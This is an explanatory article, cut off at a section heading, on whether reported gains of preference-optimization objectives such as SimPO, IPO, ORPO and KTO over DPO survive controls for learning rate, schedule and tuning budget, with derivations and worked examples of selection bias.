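# How much preference optimization progress survives controls for training schedule and tuning

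## What is preference optimization, and what is a training confound?

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, so that the model comes to favour the better kind. Human raters or another AI model do the marking. This training usually comes late, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Since 2023 the usual baseline has been Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to an older, more laborious pipeline. Dozens of papers have since proposed a different objective, meaning the loss function that training minimizes, and most of them report gains over DPO. It is unclear how much of those gains comes from the new objectives and how much from differences in how long each team trained its models,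 what step size it used and how much it tuned the settings by trial and error.

Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert lists several models from 2025 that used DPO or a variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model, but not the best one.

### The pipeline that DPO shortened

The older pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from the SFT model and ask raters to mark the better one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other. From these pairs a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to preferences:

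$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

In the reinforcement learning stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. The quantity to maximize is

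$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that price the model could wander off to answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. The whole procedure is expensive, since it involves several networks and fresh text from the model throughout training.

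Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that this maximization has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the model:

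$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the trainable model in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l\big)$$

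Here $\rho_w$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\rho_l$ is the same quantity for the other answer. Each log-ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference model. Training averages the loss over all pairs in the dataset. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

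The larger $\beta$ is, the closer training keeps the model to the reference model. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the other by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin inside $\sigma$ is 1 and the loss has dropped to 0.31. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margin is only 0.1 and the loss is still 0.64, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes, so, as Lambert points out, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided the other answer's log-probability falls faster.

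### Four later objectives

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) presents nine objectives in one notation. Besides DPO, four of them matter most here. In their formulas, $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are again the two log-ratios from the DPO loss.

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) replaces the logistic curve with a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

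*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO to stop DPO from overfitting when preferences look certain. If one answer always beats another in the data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows towards infinity, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the reference model no longer constrains the trained model. Such one-sided data are common because an answer that 80 percent of raters prefer can easily win every time when there are only a few comparisons. IPO gives the gap a finite target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$.

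SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the resulting per-token averages of the preferred and the other answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w - s_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Meng and colleagues wanted to score answers during training by their average log-probability per token, the measure that roughly guides generation. They found that after DPO training, the preferred answer scored higher on this measure in only about half of the training pairs. The extra term $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score has to exceed the other's.

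ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) merges SFT with preference training. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the length-averaged probabilities of the two answers, $p = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed *ORPO* to avoid both a separate SFT stage and a reference model. The first term of its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

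KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) does not need pairs at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta\rho_w - z_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_l\,\sigma(z_{\text{ref}} - \beta\rho_l)$$

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to learn from single answers marked good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. The baseline $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's average drift from the reference model, scaled by $\beta$, and the two $\lambda$ weights set how much good and bad examples count. (Meng and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term. Minimizing that version would make bad answers more probable, so the sign has to be a minus.)

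DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise objectives, meaning they depend on the gap between the two answers' scores. KTO is pointwise because it pushes each score up or down separately. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) treats the pairwise/pointwise distinction as one of the two main ways these methods differ, and the score itself as the other.

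Most of these formulas include $\beta$, but its values are not comparable across them, so running two methods at the same $\beta$ does not make for a fair comparison. Meng and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO and between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, whose scores are per-token averages and therefore much smaller.

### The two benchmarks behind most claims

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 questions from five datasets. The trained model answers each question, and a judge model compares its answer with an opponent model's. In the set-up that Meng and colleagues describe, a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. The raw win rate is the share of questions on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer.

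Judge models tend to prefer longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length, and most papers lead with it. The adjustment can be large. It raises the win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, which writes fairly short answers, from 38.1 to 51.1 percent.

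Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but it compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, from March 2023. The standard win rate isn't corrected for length, which can change how methods rank. In one of Meng and colleagues' four set-ups, CPO, a method with an SFT term, had a higher win rate than SimPO on Arena-Hard (22.6% vs 21.0%) but a lower length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (23.8% vs 32.1%). CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers.

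Neither benchmark has enough prompts to measure small differences reliably. If every prompt counted as a win or a loss, a 25 percent win rate on 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone.

### The vocabulary of a training run

A training run feeds the dataset to the model in batches and changes the model's weights a little after each one. The learning rate sets the size of each change. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. UltraFeedback, the preference dataset in many of these papers, has about 61,000 pairs, so an epoch at 128 pairs a batch takes just under 480 updates.

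The learning rate usually changes during training according to a schedule, with a warmup from near zero to a peak and then a decay. Meng and colleagues, for instance, warmed up over the first tenth of the run and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. A restart raises the learning rate again after it has decayed. A team can introduce restarts almost without noticing by splitting training into rounds and launching each round as a new run with its own warmup and peak.

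The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with somewhat different scores, so repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses and training does not learn, such as the peak learning rate, the number of epochs, $\beta$ or $\gamma$. A method's tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter combinations a team tries before it reports the best result. Budgets grow quickly because each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of combinations. Meng and colleagues list four learning rates for every method. They list three values of $\beta$ for DPO, so a full grid has 12 combinations. They list two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO, so a full grid has 48.

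### What a training confound is

A training confound is a difference in schedule, training length or tuning budget that varies together with the objective and could explain the gain.

Suppose a team invents a loss, tries it with six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, and reports the best of the 24 runs. For comparison, it runs DPO once, with the defaults from the 2023 paper ($\beta = 0.1$ and a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$). The new loss wins by three points. The new objective may be better, but DPO might also have gained three points from 24 runs, and the best of 24 noisy runs is partly the result of luck. The team can't tell which explanation is right, because the tuning budget changed along with the objective. Even DPO under another name would very probably have beaten the single DPO run if it had been given the same 24 runs.

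Results with DPO's default settings were never a serious estimate of its best performance. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned $\beta$ in their larger experiments and that the results might understate the method's performance. They also used a different value, 0.5, for summarization. Lambert recalls that it took the field until about autumn 2023, some months after the paper, to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Meng and colleagues warned in 2024 that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of careful tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak.

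In the ORPO paper, Hong and colleagues trained DPO and ORPO unequally. They fixed DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1 and trained DPO for three epochs, keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the lowest evaluation loss. ORPO was trained for ten epochs, with the checkpoint chosen the same way for most models, and its weight $\lambda$ was different for each of the three larger models. DPO's learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, five times both the original default and the highest rate that Meng and colleagues later searched.

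ORPO's lead may still be real despite these differences. DPO's best checkpoint was usually the first or second, so seven more epochs would hardly have helped it, and ORPO's run also has to accomplish what SFT does. The difference in learning rate is harder to dismiss. Measuring its effect would require another experiment, ideally a matched comparison, in which the methods share data, starting model, training length and tuning budget and differ only in their objective.

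### Three things "better" can mean

Even a careful experimenter has to decide what a matched comparison should establish, because "method A beats method B" can be three different claims:

- A is better at its best setting: its highest achievable score is above B's, however long the search for it takes.
- A is better for a given search effort: after the same number of trials, A's best result is ahead.
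- A is better at default settings: someone who runs both without any tuning gets more from A.

The claims can disagree about the same two methods. Take these invented win rates:

| Settings tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only | 20 | 14 |
| Best of 4 | 22 | 21 |
| Best of 24 | 23 | 25 |

If 24 settings are enough to find each method's best score, B's best is higher than A's. A does better at default settings and when only four runs are possible. A paper that compares B's 25 with A's 20 reports correct numbers but doesn't show any of these three results.

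A theorist asking whether a loss function captures preferences better needs results at each method's best settings. A developer with a fixed compute budget needs the equal-search result, and someone who runs a library without tuning needs the result at defaults. Published experiments also support different claims. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for every method to find its best performance, which is evidence about best settings. In one comparison of DPO with other losses, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept everything identical except the hyperparameters unique to each method, which is close to a test at defaults. However, Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs from method to method, so a single shared rate can favour one loss by accident.

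Meng and colleagues' own comparison is harder to classify. They tuned every method and reported the best result for each, which suits a claim about performance at the best settings, provided that DPO's best setting is among the 12 combinations they tried. It doesn't suit a claim about equal search effort, because they tried 48 combinations for SimPO. The larger grid is partly inherent to SimPO, since $\gamma$ is one of its hyperparameters and somebody has to choose its value. An objective with an extra hyperparameter can perform better at its best settings and still be the worse choice for a team that can do only ten runs.

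## How can a learning rate, a schedule or a larger search look like a better objective?

An objective affects a model only through its gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight. The optimizer then rescales the gradient, the learning rate multiplies the result, the schedule varies the learning rate over the run, and the team picks one of several runs to report. Each of these steps can raise a new method's score even if its objective is no better.

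### The DPO gradient

Write $\Delta = \rho_w - \rho_l$ for the gap between the two log-ratios, so that the DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the chain rule adds a factor of $\beta$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the rest of the gradient:

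$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training steps against the gradient, so each step follows the bracket, raising the preferred answer's log-probability and lowering the other's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ gives each pair its own weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.5 before the model has moved, rises towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way on a pair, and falls towards 0 as the gap widens in the right direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the method could make the model degenerate. The $\beta$ in front is the same for every pair.

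| Gap $\Delta$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

At a gap of 20, a run with $\beta = 0.1$ has largely stopped learning from a pair, while a run with $\beta = 0.01$ still gives that pair 90 percent of its starting weight. A smaller $\beta$ therefore keeps widening the gaps for longer.

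Changing $\beta$ also changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. Suppose one pair already has a gap of 50 and another has a gap of −10, meaning the model has moved the wrong way on it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second pair counts about 109 times as much as the first. With $\beta = 0.01$, it counts only 1.4 times as much. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows by derivation that SimPO's $\beta$ likewise changes both the weighting of the pairs and the scale of the gradient.

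Any loss that depends only on $\Delta$ has a gradient with the same bracket, multiplied by a different weight that is also a function of $\Delta$. Such a loss can change only how the weight varies as the gap grows, and changing DPO's $\beta$ does that too. If a team tunes the new loss's settings but leaves DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, it compares a tuned weight curve with a default one.

### What the optimizer cancels

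In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each update is the gradient times the learning rate, so doubling the loss is the same as doubling the learning rate. A team could present twice the DPO loss as a new objective, compare it with DPO at the same learning rate, and beat DPO whenever that rate was too low.

Changing $\beta$ in DPO also changes the size of the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using plain SGD at one fixed learning rate and several values of $\beta$, with five seeds each. The size of the first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2 percent. The model drifted furthest from the reference model at an intermediate $\beta$, although in theory a smaller $\beta$ allows more drift. The KL divergence per token reached 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$,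 while at the smallest $\beta$, 0.0005, the model hardly moved.

Kruzhilov explains the hump with a threshold. Suppose that updates on a pair become negligible once $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ drops below some small number $c$. Setting the two equal and solving for the gap gives the point at which training effectively stops:

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{c} - 1\right)$$

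If $\beta$ is below $2c$, the gradient is under the threshold from the start and the model does not change. The stopping gap is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6c$ and shrinks above that. In the Qwen3 runs, $c$ was roughly 0.0006.

The threshold combines gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of updates. So the $\beta$ that moves the model furthest depends on the schedule and the training length, and a $\beta$ that a team tuned for one epoch may be wrong for three. (The model that has moved furthest is not necessarily the best one, but the best setting can shift for the same reason.)

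The problem isn't visible in the loss curve, because the loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. A gap $\Delta$ of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 100 at $\beta = 0.01$ both give a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov found pairs of runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence differed several-fold, so choosing $\beta$ by the lowest validation loss is unsound.

Most preference optimization runs use Adam or its variant AdamW, which behave differently from SGD. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square for every weight in the model, and updates that weight by

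$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiply the loss by 10, and both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ grow tenfold. The factor cancels, except for the trace of it that $\epsilon$ leaves behind. "Twice DPO" is then just DPO.

At the first update, the derivative of IPO's loss with respect to the gap is $-1/\tau$, and that of DPO's is $-\beta/2$. When $\tau$ and $\beta$ are both 0.01, these are −100 and −0.005, which differ by a factor of 20,000. No single SGD learning rate could suit both losses, but Adam cancels the difference in scale, so their first updates are nearly the same.

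Two things limit the cancellation. First, if $\beta$ is small enough, the gradients become comparable to $\epsilon$ and the updates shrink again. Kruzhilov saw runs stall this way under AdamW on UltraFeedback at a very small $\beta$. Second, many teams clip gradients, scaling down any whose total size exceeds a cap. Gorbatovski and colleagues set the cap at 2. Because clipping depends on absolute size, it cuts every batch's gradient to the same length when a loss has huge gradients, but preserves the differences between batches when the gradients are small.

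Adam also can't cancel the relative weights of the pairs, which are part of the objective. But it compensates for much of any slow decline that those weights share. As the gaps widen and the gradient shrinks, the $\sqrt{v}$ that Adam divides by shrinks too, so the updates stay fairly large as long as the gradients from successive batches point in similar directions. The size of each step therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and its schedule.

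Under Adam, raising the learning rate and lowering $\beta$ both tend to move the model further from its starting point. A new loss can look better than DPO just because its weight curve suits the shared learning rate and DPO's does not. Searching over $\beta$ and the learning rate together addresses this, since a search over one at a poor value of the other can miss the best combination.

### When different losses point the same way

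Some objectives are more alike than their formulas suggest. In the 2025 first version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues proved that the gradients of five losses line up with DPO's as $\beta$ goes to zero:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_X}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_X\|} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\|}$$

Here $X$ can be IPO, SimPO or one of three pointwise losses (NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero). Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction.

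IPO is the easiest case. If we call its hyperparameter $\beta$ instead of $\tau$, the derivative of its loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $2\big(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)$. When $\beta$ is tiny, $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$ dwarfs $\Delta$, so the derivative is close to $-1/\beta$ for every pair. DPO's derivative approaches $-\beta/2$ for every pair. These constants differ greatly in size, but both are negative and neither depends on the pair. On a given batch, both losses therefore widen all the gaps with equal weight, and their updates point in the same direction.

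The pointwise losses also have nearly the same gradient direction as DPO when $\beta$ is tiny. APO-Zero, for instance, is $-\sigma(\beta\rho_w) + \sigma(\beta\rho_l)$. The slope of $\sigma$ at zero is 1/4, so the gradient is close to $-\tfrac{\beta}{4}(\nabla_\theta\rho_w - \nabla_\theta\rho_l)$, a constant times DPO's direction.

The size of $\beta\Delta$ decides how close a run is to this limit. The table shows how strongly DPO and IPO widen a gap that has already reached 20, as a share of their strength at the start of training:

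| $\beta$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | −300% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 96% |

At $\beta = 0.001$ the two losses are nearly interchangeable at that gap. At $\beta = 0.1$ they push the gap in opposite directions, because IPO's target is only 5 and its gradient narrows the gap toward that target. A comparison of DPO and IPO at a very small $\beta$ should show little difference, and a large reported gain would suggest a cause other than the loss.

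The theorem is less informative about ordinary training. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that DPO's best $\beta$ ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, depending on the model and the task. At 0.003, even a pair with a gap of 100 keeps a weight of 0.43, so the limit is a fair description. At 0.1, the limit stops being accurate early in the run. SimPO's best $\beta$, which is applied to per-token scores, ranged from 0.5 to 20. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the best combination was $\beta = 20$ with $\gamma = 1$, which is far from uniform weighting because the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.05 as the gap grows from zero to 0.2 per token.

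For answers of unequal length, the theorem links SimPO to a length-normalized DPO, not to standard DPO. The first version of the paper writes all probabilities in length-normalized form, including those in DPO, whereas standard DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. If the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, SimPO divides their terms in the bracket by 400 and 200. The rejected answer then gets twice the relative weight it has in standard DPO, so the directions differ at any $\beta$.

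Finally, the limit holds for a model with fixed weights, but training changes the weights. Lowering $\beta$ also lets the gaps grow, so $\beta\Delta$ may become large by the end of a run even though $\beta$ is small. Gorbatovski and colleagues cautioned that the gradients may differ when $\beta$ is not close to zero, and inferred only that performance should be similar when $\beta$ is small. In their experiments, pairwise methods outperformed pointwise ones on an 8-billion-parameter model, although both kinds share the limiting direction. The 2026 version of the paper no longer includes the theorem. The theorem is still a reason to suspect small differences between these losses, but it can't replace an experiment.

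### Warmup, decay and the peak learning rate

A one-dimensional example shows why the learning rate usually rises and then falls. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the best value and $h$ is the curvature. Each batch gives the gradient $hw$ plus random noise $\xi$ with variance $s^2$. One SGD step gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta h)\,w - \eta\,\xi$$

If $\eta$ is above $2/h$, the factor $1 - \eta h$ is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Neural networks often start training in regions of high curvature, where a large learning rate is unstable. Warmup keeps the steps small until the model reaches flatter regions, where the peak rate is stable.

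Below the stability limit, $w$ eventually stops improving and jitters around zero. Its variance settles at $\eta s^2 / \big(h(2 - \eta h)\big)$, so when $\eta$ is small, halving the learning rate roughly halves the variance. A high rate makes fast progress but leaves the model jittering, and decaying the rate at the end removes much of the jitter.

A model's score depends on where in the learning rate schedule the team takes the checkpoint. Suppose a team trains a model with DPO for three epochs, with the learning rate decaying linearly to zero, and the checkpoint after the first epoch scores best. The learning rate at that point is still about two thirds of its peak. A one-epoch run would have decayed fully over the same data and might have scored higher. If the new method's best checkpoint comes at the end of its own schedule, only the new method benefits from the full decay.

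Training length matters too. The sum of the learning rates over all updates is a rough guide to how far a run can move the model. A schedule with a short linear warmup and a linear or cosine decay to zero averages half its peak rate. Holding the rate constant at that peak doubles the total, and so does adding a second epoch that restarts from the peak. Training in several rounds with restarts can therefore increase the total without any change to the loss function.

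In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) studied how much a schedule's exact shape matters, separately from the base learning rate, the peak value that multiplies it. They used three small tasks: a linear regression, a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and an 8-million-parameter language model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They drew random shapes from each of eight schedule families and, on the two neural networks, tried each shape with 16 base learning rates. They then retrained the most promising schedules with 100 seeds each. The CIFAR-10 search alone took more than ten million runs.

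Among schedules with both warmup and decay, the base learning rate mattered far more than the schedule family. The constant schedule did worse on every task. One family could take almost any shape and had no built-in warmup or decay, but its best schedules had both. On the two neural networks, the best schedules spent 10 to 30 percent of training on warmup.

The schedule's shape still made some difference. The best flexible schedules gave the language model a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 26.6 to 26.7, against 27.2 for the standard cosine. On CIFAR-10, with the base learning rate tuned for both kinds of schedule, their training error was 6.3 to 6.4 percent, almost a third lower than cosine's 9.2 percent.

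These numbers are weak evidence for how large the effect is in preference optimization. Naganuma and colleagues trained their models from scratch, scored them mainly on training loss, and deliberately stopped before most runs levelled off. Preference optimization starts from a capable model and aims for a high win rate, which can get worse while the training loss is still falling. Even within the study, the best schedule shape depended on the task and on the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's weights during training. For linear regression, the best schedule had no warmup.

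The procedural advice applies here more readily. Naganuma and colleagues recommend retuning the base learning rate whenever the schedule changes, since a good schedule shape can look bad at the wrong rate. The same reasoning applies to changing the loss, and it is also a reason not to copy baseline scores from other papers. For instance, Gorbatovski and colleagues warmed up over 3 percent of the run and then used linear decay, while Meng and colleagues used a longer warmup and cosine decay. Comparing a new result from one setup with an old DPO score from the other mixes the effect of the objective with that of the schedule.

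### The best of *n* trials

Even if the loss, the learning rate and the schedule have no effect on average, a team can get a higher score by trying more settings. Suppose each trial's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, and let $F(v)$ be the probability that one trial scores at most $v$. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all of them are:

$$P(\text{best} \le v) = F(v)^n$$

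The expected best score follows by differentiating this to get the density of the best score, $nF(v)^{n-1}f(v)$, and averaging $v$ over it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \int v\,n\,F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\,dv$$

where $f$ is the density of a single trial. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the result is the mean plus $a_n s$, where $a_n$ depends only on the number of trials. The last column below assumes a standard deviation of 2 points.

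| Trials | $a_n$ | Expected gain over one trial, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 4.5 |

If an exact copy of DPO under a new name gets 24 trials and DPO gets one, the copy wins by 3.9 points on average. Going from one trial to 12 adds 3.3 points, while going from 12 to 48 adds only 1.2. Meng and colleagues' lists imply full grids of 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO, so under these assumptions SimPO's larger grid would add about 1.2 points.

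Real searches depart from these assumptions, mostly in ways that shrink the gain. Neighbouring points on a grid tend to score alike, so 24 of them count as fewer than 24 independent trials. A real method can't score higher than its best setting allows, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit. Default settings are also seldom random draws. A good default puts the untuned baseline above the mean, so it loses by less, but a default that suits the model badly makes it lose by more.

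A team can estimate the curve from its own search without any further training. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed replacing $F$ with the observed scores. For $N$ completed trials with scores sorted from lowest to highest, $v_1$ to $v_N$, and no ties, their estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

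The bracket is the estimated probability that $v_i$ is the best of $n$ draws. Suppose five DPO runs have win rates of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24. With one trial, the expected best win rate is their mean, 21. With two trials, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best is 22.1. If a paper reports only the 24, readers can't tell that a typical single run would have scored three points less.

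The estimate tends to be too low because the formula can draw the same run twice, in which case the second draw adds nothing. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and derived an unbiased alternative. Averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different runs gives 22.4 instead of 22.1. The formula also assumes random search. With a grid, or with settings that someone adjusted by hand after seeing earlier results, the trials are not independent and the curve is only a rough guide.

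Dodge and colleagues showed that which model scores best can depend on how much computing is used for tuning. They tuned two classifiers of film-review sentiment, a logistic regression and a convolutional neural network, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to about 10 trials, and the neural network was ahead after that. In another test, they compared three ways of representing words on a similar task. The simplest was best with less than two hours of computing, another was best with about six hours to a day, and the third was best with ten days.

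### Real tuning and lucky noise

The 3.9 points in the example can come from two sources. Some settings really are better than others, and some merely had a good draw of seeds or test prompts. Write the score of a setting as its true quality $q$, which varies between settings with variance $\sigma_q^2$, plus noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If both are normal and independent, the share of the selected run's advantage that is real is, on average,

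$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Suppose the total standard deviation is 2 points and the noise alone has a standard deviation of 1.5. The total variance is then 4 and the noise variance is 2.25, so 44 percent of the variance comes from real differences between settings. Of the 3.9 points, about 1.7 reflect a better setting and 2.2 are luck. A noise level of 1.5 is realistic for AlpacaEval 2, given its sampling error. Runs scored on the same prompts share part of that error, and the shared part doesn't favor one run over another, but differences between seeds add more noise.

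The lucky part of the gain tends to vanish when the team reruns the chosen setting with new seeds and scores it on prompts that played no role in the choice. The real part survives the rerun and benefits anyone who adopts the setting, but only tuning DPO with the same number of trials can show whether it comes from the new objective. A paper that repeats its final run with five seeds but never tunes its baseline has therefore addressed luck but not the effect of the larger search.

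Naganuma and colleagues could compute the best possible schedule for their linear regression task. The winners of their random search, each the best of 3,600 shapes, appeared to beat it when every score was averaged over 100 seeds. When they scored the winners again with 1,000 seeds, the computed optimum did better. They suspect that the apparent advantage came from selection bias, together with the uneven distribution of final losses in this task. Preference optimization papers usually choose from far fewer trials, but they also average over far fewer seeds.

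Averaging an objective's top few runs can show whether its lead depends on a single run. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues' best ORPO run beat their best DPO run by 28.3 to 26.8 percent, but the top three runs averaged 25.7 percent for ORPO and 26.2 percent for DPO. ORPO's best score may have been luck, or ORPO may have a narrow range of good settings. Repeating the best ORPO run with more seeds would show which explanation is right.

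Giving both methods the same number of trials removes the systematic advantage, but their best scores can still differ by chance. If DPO and its renamed copy each get 24 trials under the assumptions above, the difference between their best scores averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can also search over the objective itself. A researcher who tries ten versions of a loss and publishes the best is selecting for a high score, even if every version had the same hyperparameter budget as DPO. If all ten were really equal to DPO and their final scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would on average score 1.5 points above their common mean. Readers can't correct for this if they see only the published version.

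## How do the claimed gains compare with the effect of tuning DPO alone?

SimPO and RainbowPO, two successors to DPO, beat it by roughly 4 to 10 points of length-controlled win rate in the papers that introduced them. When both effects are put on the same scale, changing only DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ can shift a model's rating by several times as much.

### SimPO's lead over DPO

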